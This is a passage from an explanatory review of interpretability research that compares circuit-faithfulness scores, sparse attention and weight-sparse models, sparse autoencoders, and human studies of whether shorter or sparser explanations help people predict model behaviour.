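Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The circuit found on the mixed data is faithful on both. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for entity binding and 2 per cent in neither. It looks like two circuits merged into one, and measuring its faithfulness would not reveal this.

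The same problem can arise unintentionally within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, while 86 had circuits that worked in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

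Rai and colleagues found their circuits with attribution and patching, but learned gates should have the same problem. Training fits one set of gates to the average loss over all examples. If half the examples need one group of parts and half need another, the gates for both groups stay open and the circuit matches the model on all the examples. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the examples by their attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need testing.

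### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question the assumption behind all these methods that a circuit with a better faithfulness score is closer to the true circuit. The parts in a circuit receive some of their inputs from removed parts, so replacing those inputs changes what the circuit computes. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a − b), with a = 3 and b = 1. It outputs 2 in the full model, but 3 if b comes from a removed part and is replaced with zero. A circuit can score well because it happens to be robust to such changes.

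They took known circuits for four tasks and made many altered versions of the same size by swapping some parts for others. They scored each version by its KL divergence from the full model. On separate prompts, they then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model, or, for the task with years, a valid answer. The table shows how often the score preferred the version that did worse on the separate prompts:

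| Replacement used for the score | Another prompt's output | Average output | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the years task with zero replacement, choosing by the score was no better than a coin flip, and wrong choices were on average 25.5 points less accurate than the alternative. With outputs from other prompts as the replacement, wrong choices were rarer and only 1 to 4 points less accurate on average. Part of that advantage arises because the separate test also used outputs from other prompts. Some disagreement between the score and the test is also expected, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it the same.

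Errors were more frequent among circuits from real discovery methods, including EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. With outputs from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs. Geng and colleagues also restored some of the full model's signals to the circuits in 100 persistent errors. This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of them, which supports their explanation, though they selected these cases rather than drawing them at random.

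Even the separate test checks only answers, and two circuits can give the same answers in different ways. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a perfectly faithful circuit may still misrepresent the model's computation. Geng and colleagues therefore included ten small models whose mechanisms are known. In one of them, they compared the true circuit with altered versions, replacing the outputs of removed parts with zero. The worse circuit scored better in 72 per cent of these comparisons, and the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they used outputs from other prompts instead of zero, the worse circuit scored better in 1 per cent of the same comparisons.

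## Are models trained to be sparse easier to understand?

Gates on a frozen model can only find circuits that are already there, and these can be large. Edge Pruning removed more than 99.9 per cent of the edges in CodeLlama-13B, but the circuits that remained still had over a thousand. Another approach is to train the model so that each behaviour uses fewer parts. Researchers have tried this with zeros in the attention weights, in the model's own weights, and in the features that a second network extracts from the model's internal vectors. Most of this work uses neither sparsemax nor hard concrete gates.

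### Closing attention edges under a cap on the loss

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) take a trained language model and train it further with a gate on every attention edge, the link between a token and one it can attend to. Each gate multiplies the ordinary softmax weight by 0 or 1. The gate for tokens i and j is 1 with probability Sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is token i's query and kⱼ is token j's key. The gates are trained with Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator, so the zeros in the forward pass are exact.

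In GPT-2, the attention score z is qᵢ·kⱼ divided by 8, so the scores in the running example correspond to dot products of 9.6, 6.4, 0.8 and −4. The first two gates are almost always open, the third is open 69 per cent of the time and the fourth 2 per cent. If only the first two are open, the weights are (0.457, 0.307, 0, 0). They add up to 0.764 rather than 1 because the method does not rescale them.

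This lets a head attend to nothing, which softmax and sparsemax do not allow. Lowering all four scores by 2 leaves the softmax weights unchanged but closes nearly all the gates. Heads in ordinary models often put most of their weight on the first token of the text, but in the gated GPT-2 this almost disappeared from the sixth layer onwards.

Training solves a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ.

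The expected number is the sum of all the gate probabilities, and τ is a cap set slightly above the original model's loss. In practice, training minimises

expected open gates + λ(loss − τ),

while λ rises if the loss is above the cap and falls if it is below. A low λ makes closing gates the priority, and a high λ makes prediction the priority. DiffMask sets its masks in the same way.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
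|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Cap on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Active edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Active edges per token in each head | about 0.07 | about 1.1 |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the caps. (The active edges per token come from multiplying out the percentages, assuming that they count only the tokens each token is allowed to see.)

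The loss therefore rose slightly, and the true increase may be larger, because the original models did not get the extra training. A smaller test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model is fairer, since both the dense and the sparse version trained on 5 billion more tokens. With about 0.4 per cent of edges active, the sparse version found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 for the dense one. On a similar task with a hidden password, the sparse version scored 92.2 and the dense one 92.5. Draye and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the texts were at most 8,192 tokens long.

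### What happens to the circuits?

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They ranked the heads by this effect and kept just enough of the top ones to reproduce 90 per cent of the preference. They did the same for individual edges.

When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the circuit had 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Most of the heads in the sparse circuit clearly followed a known copying pattern, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance. On the other four tasks (the name and year tasks for GPT-2, and a longer name task and a code-documentation task for OLMo), the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

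Part of the drop in edges is automatic, because a closed edge cannot be part of a circuit. The whole GPT-2 model had about 450 times fewer active edges after training, and OLMo about 230 times fewer, so the circuits shrank less than the models did. The drop in heads is more informative because the penalty does not count heads, although several heads ended up almost inactive.

The zeros also helped with attribution graphs, which show how features inside a model influence one another. Draye and colleagues built these graphs by training a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the model's MLP blocks using many features, only a few of them active at once. A feature at one token can influence a feature at another only through attention, and dozens of heads may carry a single influence. On average across ten graphs for GPT-2, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and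 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs to account for 90 per cent of each influence. Computing these contributions took minutes instead of hours per graph, because a closed edge contributes exactly zero and the program can skip it.

In one example, the model had to complete 'The opposite of "large" is'. Five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", while in the original model it took more than forty heads to carry that share. All five copied information from the word "large" to the end of the prompt. Their keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large", which plausibly explains why they attended to that word. Draye and colleagues could not repeat this analysis on OLMo because training a transcoder for a model of that size takes too much compute.

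However, an explanation of the sparse model does not explain the original. On the name and year tasks, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The active edges in a sparse head matched 5 to 10 per cent of the strongest edges in the corresponding original head, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues regard reorganising the model as the purpose of the method, but it means that anyone who wants to rely on the simpler explanation also has to use the sparse model.

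### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models from scratch on Python code, forcing many of their weights to be zero. After each step of AdamW, a standard version of gradient descent, the program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The models also keep only one in four activations, the numbers that pass between the parts of the network.

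This method uses no gates or penalty, and it needs no relaxation because a weight of zero can still get a gradient. If a weight w multiplies an input x, the derivative of the product with respect to w is x, even when w is 0. A removed weight therefore gets a new value at every step, and it returns if that value is larger than the smallest weight the program keeps. Sparsemax, by contrast, passes no gradient to the score of an item outside its support.

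Finding the circuits does require a trained mask. The mask has one parameter for each neuron or channel, which stays in the circuit if its parameter is positive. The masks train much like straight-through gates, with the derivative of a sigmoid in the backward pass. Training minimises the loss on one task plus the size of the circuit, with each removed neuron or channel fixed at its average activation.

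Each of the 20 test tasks offers two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned in the first section is an average over these tasks. It compares the number of edges in circuits from a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

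With the total number of weights fixed, keeping fewer of them nonzero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and the paper reports that it was hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, one of the researchers writes that having to train new models is a downside, but one they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

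### Smaller, or better understood?

A circuit with 16 times fewer edges is smaller by definition, but the paper on weight-sparse transformers calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". The researchers therefore tried to understand three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

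The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should make particular mistakes. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should fail on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice.

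The full sparse model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. This is much better evidence of understanding than the edge counts, because the explanation predicted errors that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that value. The researchers claim only a partly interpretable account of this circuit.

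The researchers chose these three circuits because they seemed simple, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. They reported no similar attempt to read a dense model's circuits, so the study does not measure how much easier the sparse ones were to understand. The circuits' components also have other uses. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

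Researchers also dispute whether the circuits are faithful. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". The original paper acknowledges that fixing removed parts at their average is an imperfect test, and Geng and colleagues found that scores based on it can favour the worse of two circuits. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

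### Can sparse weights explain a dense model?

The paper on weight-sparse transformers also tries to use sparse models to study dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the channel that stores the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

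Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix W of the dense model by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Given internal vectors h from a small sample of text, they minimise

the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together.

The algorithm alternates between updating A and B and enforces the limit by keeping only the largest entries. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can remove these units one at a time, as they would the parts of any other circuit.

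Yan and colleagues' method reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer active connections than alternatives that preserved the model's predictions equally well, and it used less than 1 per cent as much data. They tested it on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but in the larger models they replaced only one matrix. When they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, they also had to fine-tune the nonzero entries. Their main measure is again the size of the circuit, so the results show that the method can get small circuits from dense models with relatively little data, but not that people understand them better.

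### Can anyone explain a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closer to testing understanding by asking whether a short description could predict when a nonzero weight matters. For each weight they sampled, they set it to zero and collected the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to identify these places based on the nearby tokens. One function, for a weight in the code model, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

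To test a function, they restored the weight only on tokens where the function returned "true" and measured the recovery, which is the fraction of the added loss that this removed. They then did the same for tokens where it returned "false". Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it on the "true" tokens leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it on the "false" tokens leaves an increase of 0.0008, the recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and returns "true" for no more than half of all tokens. The limit on "true" tokens excludes functions that return "true" nearly everywhere.

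They tested four models. Two were the story models that Drori had trained, with the same architecture but only one of them sparse. The robust rate counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text reliably clears the bar:

| Weights that pass | Text used to write the function | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
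| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract says 12 to 31 per cent of weights in sparse models are interpretable, which does not match any of these columns.)

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where the sparse model's robust rate is more than six times the dense model's. Testing on new text is necessary because even the dense models appeared to have many interpretable weights on the text used to write the functions (second column). The ranking of the four models stayed the same when different language models wrote the functions, although the pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points.

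The result is still modest, since at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the robust test in every model. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and in the sparse models roughly a quarter of them did. Some of the failures may come from the functions, which can easily check for a particular word but not whether a phrase refers to a person. The test may also be unfair to dense models, because if one spreads a concept over many weights, people might understand the group even though no single weight has a simple description.

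Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, a description that a weight matters after "import" does not identify which prediction the weight changes, or explain why.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original model as it is and looks for zeros in a new description of its internal vectors. It turns a vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, then tries to rebuild x:

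f = σ(W₁(x − b₁)) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept, even if each of the model's own neurons responds to several. The function σ creates the zeros, and there are several choices for it. Here is what they do to the scores of the running example, before any further training:

| Function | Activations | What controls the number of active features |
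|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0) | An L1 penalty |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0) | Learned thresholds and an L0 penalty |
| Top-k, k = 2 | (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0) | The chosen k |
| Sparsemax | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | The scores |

ReLU zeros only negative scores, so it needs a penalty to push more of them below zero. An L1 penalty does this but also shrinks the activations that remain. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage by leaving scores above a threshold unchanged. Top-k needs no penalty but gives every input the same number of features. BatchTopK fixes only the total for a batch, so the number can vary from input to input.

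*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsemax to let the number of features vary with the input. It also changes the architecture to a form of attention, with the vector x as the query. The keys and values come from the same learned set of concept vectors, and sparsemax sets the weight of each concept.

A drawback of sparsemax is that its activations always sum to 1, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of the value vectors. If x doubles, the scores double and the activations become (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). This changes the mix of concepts when only their strength should change.

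Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on vectors from CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. They rebuilt the vectors using only the features most often active for a given class, then measured how well CLIP classified the images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where the original vectors gave 67.3 per cent:

| | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
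| ReLU | 3.1% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| BatchTopK | 1.6% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| ReLU, attention architecture | 3.9% | 24.1% | 36.3% | 63.9% |
| Sparsemax, ordinary architecture | 7.9% | 39.7% | 55.3% | 64.7% |
| Sparsemax, attention architecture | 10.9% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

Most of the improvement over ReLU comes from sparsemax, not from the new architecture. But if the test chooses the features according to an image's true class, as the description suggests, the choice can reveal part of the answer. This might explain why 50 features did better than the original vectors on two other datasets. Wang and colleagues take that result as a sign that the features generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image.

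They also report a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Its average was 0.35 with sparsemax, 0.16 with ReLU, 0.12 with BatchTopK and 0.05 with top-k. This is the most direct evidence that the sparsemax features are easier to interpret, though the score measures image similarity, not whether people can say what a feature means. Some features still mixed concepts. One was active for both a photo of a football match and pictures unrelated to football.

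ReLU reconstructed the image vectors better than sparsemax, leaving 9.8 per cent of their variance unexplained compared with 12.9 per cent. On text vectors from GPT-2, sparsemax had the lowest reconstruction error in all eight comparisons. But the paper doesn't report how many features were active for text, and having more active features makes reconstruction easier. For images, sparsemax activated 24 features on average, while the top-k methods used 32. Retraining BatchTopK with 24 improved its accuracy on a set of food photos, so sparsemax may be useful for choosing k for other methods.

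A sparse description of a model may not require a second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features.

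## Do people understand a model better when less is shown?

Most of the evidence so far comes from measurements on models. To find out whether shorter explanations help people, researchers often test simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output from an explanation. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, then predict what the model would do with a changed input. Treviso and Martins used forward simulation in their human test, where annotators guessed a classifier's prediction from a few words.

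Experiments with people are hard to scale, so recent work often uses a language model to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a model can succeed without using the explanation. If it can work out the answer from the input alone, its success is not evidence that the explanation would help a person.

Three other papers from 2026 come close to testing whether showing people less helps:

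- *CoAX* (2026) varied the number of attributes in an explanation from one to nine, but in that comparison the participants were computer simulations of people.
- *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked real people to predict a classifier's output from a heatmap over a time series. It varied how well the heatmap matched the region that determined the output, not how much the heatmap highlighted.
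- *C²R* (2026) had three people predict when features of sparse autoencoders would be active, at five levels of sparsity. The aim was to check whether a language model could replace them as a judge, and its answers matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time.

The more direct evidence is older.

### Short rationales against random words

Select-then-predict models usually penalise long rationales, partly on the assumption that people find short ones easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* with LimitedInk, a model that keeps a chosen share of the words.

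To keep k words, LimitedInk draws k Gumbel-softmax samples at a temperature of 0.1 and takes the largest value for each word. Suppose k = 2 and the samples for four words are (0.02, 0.98, 0, 0) and (0.95, 0.03, 0.02, 0), rounded to two places. The mask is then (0.95, 0.98, 0.02, 0). If the second word had the largest value in both samples, the mask would have only one large entry. To discourage this, a penalty compares the sorted mask with a list of zeros followed by k ones. The total difference is 0.09 in the example and would be about 1 with only one large entry. Another penalty encourages unbroken phrases.

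This relaxation does not give exact zeros in training. Shen and colleagues trained five versions, which kept 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the text.

They then recruited 110 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants saw excerpts from 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly, guessed whether each full review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence. Nobody saw the same review twice. Longer excerpts should make guessing easier no matter how the words are chosen, so other participants saw randomly chosen passages with the same total length and a similar number of separate pieces.

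With 10 per cent of the text, people were right 61 per cent of the time with LimitedInk's words and 63 per cent with random ones. They were no more confident with LimitedInk's words either. The table gives F1 scores for recognising negative reviews:

| Share of the text shown | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimitedInk | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Random words | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

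LimitedInk's advantage became clear only when rationales reached 30 per cent of the review, and its overall accuracy began to level off at around 40 per cent. Shen and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of the same reviews used rationales of 10 to 30 per cent.

The shortest rationales were probably no worse than random words. Each condition had roughly 580 guesses, so a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

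The study also can't separate understanding the model from understanding the review, because the model was right about every review. Very short explanations can work, since Treviso and Martins' annotators guessed correctly 89 per cent of the time from five words of a review. The two studies used different texts and models, but the contrast suggests that the choice of words matters at least as much as their number.

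The size of each highlighted piece may matter too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much explanations helped to predict a question-answering model's output. Highlighting three features instead of one brought no further improvement, but highlighting whole sentences helped more than highlighting isolated words.

### Two features or eight?

People might want to do more with an explanation than predict a model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also measured whether people followed a model's advice and whether they corrected its mistakes. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

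Some participants had a model that used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants had a model with two features, and others had a model with six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded prediction. They varied only how they presented the model, and they picked the two most predictive features themselves instead of using a sparse relaxation.

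In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. They would have done better to copy the model, which was more accurate than they were. People reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

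The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it prices a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet at $1,516,000, which is far too high. People who saw a formula, short or long, corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction.

The second experiment confirmed these results with prices closer to the US median. In the third, people first estimated every price without a model, then revised their estimates after seeing the model's prediction. The researchers measured how far each revision moved towards that prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.2 million has moved 40 per cent of the way. This share was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. In this experiment, seeing a formula did not make people worse at correcting mistakes.

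Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. As before, participants who weren't warned corrected the model less if they saw the formula, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

That fits their explanation of information overload, but the formula in this experiment had only two features, which is not much information. A formula might also make a bad prediction look justified, and a warning would counteract that too.

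The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on whether people caught the model's mistakes, but their statistics are mixed. For the three-bathroom apartment, the p-value for this effect was 0.29 in the first experiment, 0.045 in the second and 0.001 in the third.

### What slows people down

Counting features treats them all as equally hard to understand. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and discusses their form as well as their number. A chunk could be a single feature or a typical example of a class, which can contain much more information.

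Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much harder different kinds of complexity make an explanation to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand, so this study did not use a sparse relaxation either. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so people could not rely on what they already knew. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

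Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact would change the result. The table shows how much longer correct answers took with each addition, with the range covering meals and medicines:

| Addition to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
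| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9–1.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that appears more than once in the rules. People took over 20 seconds longer with five concepts than with one, and about 10 seconds longer with ten lines than with two. They were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when each concept had a name and a separate definition than when its conditions were written out each time, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected.

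None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions and finished without a long interruption. With less capable participants or a time limit, the extra complexity might have caused more errors.

These results suggest that a short list of sparse autoencoder features may still be slow to use if each feature is an unfamiliar concept. An explanation that uses three new concepts instead of ten familiar words is shorter but may not be easier to understand.

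People also recognise familiar concepts less reliably when an explanation uses many of them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that describe an image classifier's decision as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp". One explanation of the prediction "bedroom" used 37 concepts. In a study of 125 people, participants recognised 71.7 per cent of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8, and 56.8 per cent when it used 32. Most participants wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

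Even the short version gave people limited help in predicting the classifier's output. With 8 concepts, they were correct 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for people who saw example images instead. Individual results varied widely in both groups.

### When the model itself uses fewer features

The studies of apartments, aliens and concepts varied how much people had to read. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) instead showed everyone the same number of features and varied how many the model used. They replaced the last layer of a trained network, which combines its features into a prediction, with a sparse layer fitted using the elastic net. This method adds an L1 penalty and a penalty on squared weights, and it gives exact zeros without sparsemax or random gates.

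An image classifier could then use about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, with little loss of accuracy. The next table shows what happened when Wong and colleagues let each model use only its highest-weighted features, or only the rest. There were 10 top features per class for the ImageNet photos and 5 for film-review sentences:

| Accuracy | All features | Top features only | The rest only |
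|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photos, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Reviews, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The dense review classifier worked almost as well without its top five features and was close to guessing with only those five, so someone who read only them would learn very little about how it decides. The sparse classifier matched its full accuracy using only its own top five features.

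Wong and colleagues tested whether sparsity helps people understand an image classifier. They showed participants pictures and weights of five features that the classifier uses for a class, without naming the class. Participants then chose which of three photos the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 35.6 per cent for the dense one, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

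This is the clearest evidence here that zeros inside a model can help people predict it. This may be because five features are a quarter of those the sparse model uses for a class, but a tiny part of those the dense model uses.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports no comparable test of its circuits with outside participants.

Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for flaws in a toxic-comment classifier that other researchers had retrained to stop treating words about religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. The features showed that the classifier now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered their scores by 0.03 to 0.06, which changed their labels because the scores had started just above the cutoff of 0.5.

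Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own formula in the same way. They could see that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. But seeing the formula made their participants less likely to notice the flaw. Whether a simple, visible model helps people catch mistakes may therefore depend on whether they are examining the model or using it to judge a single case.
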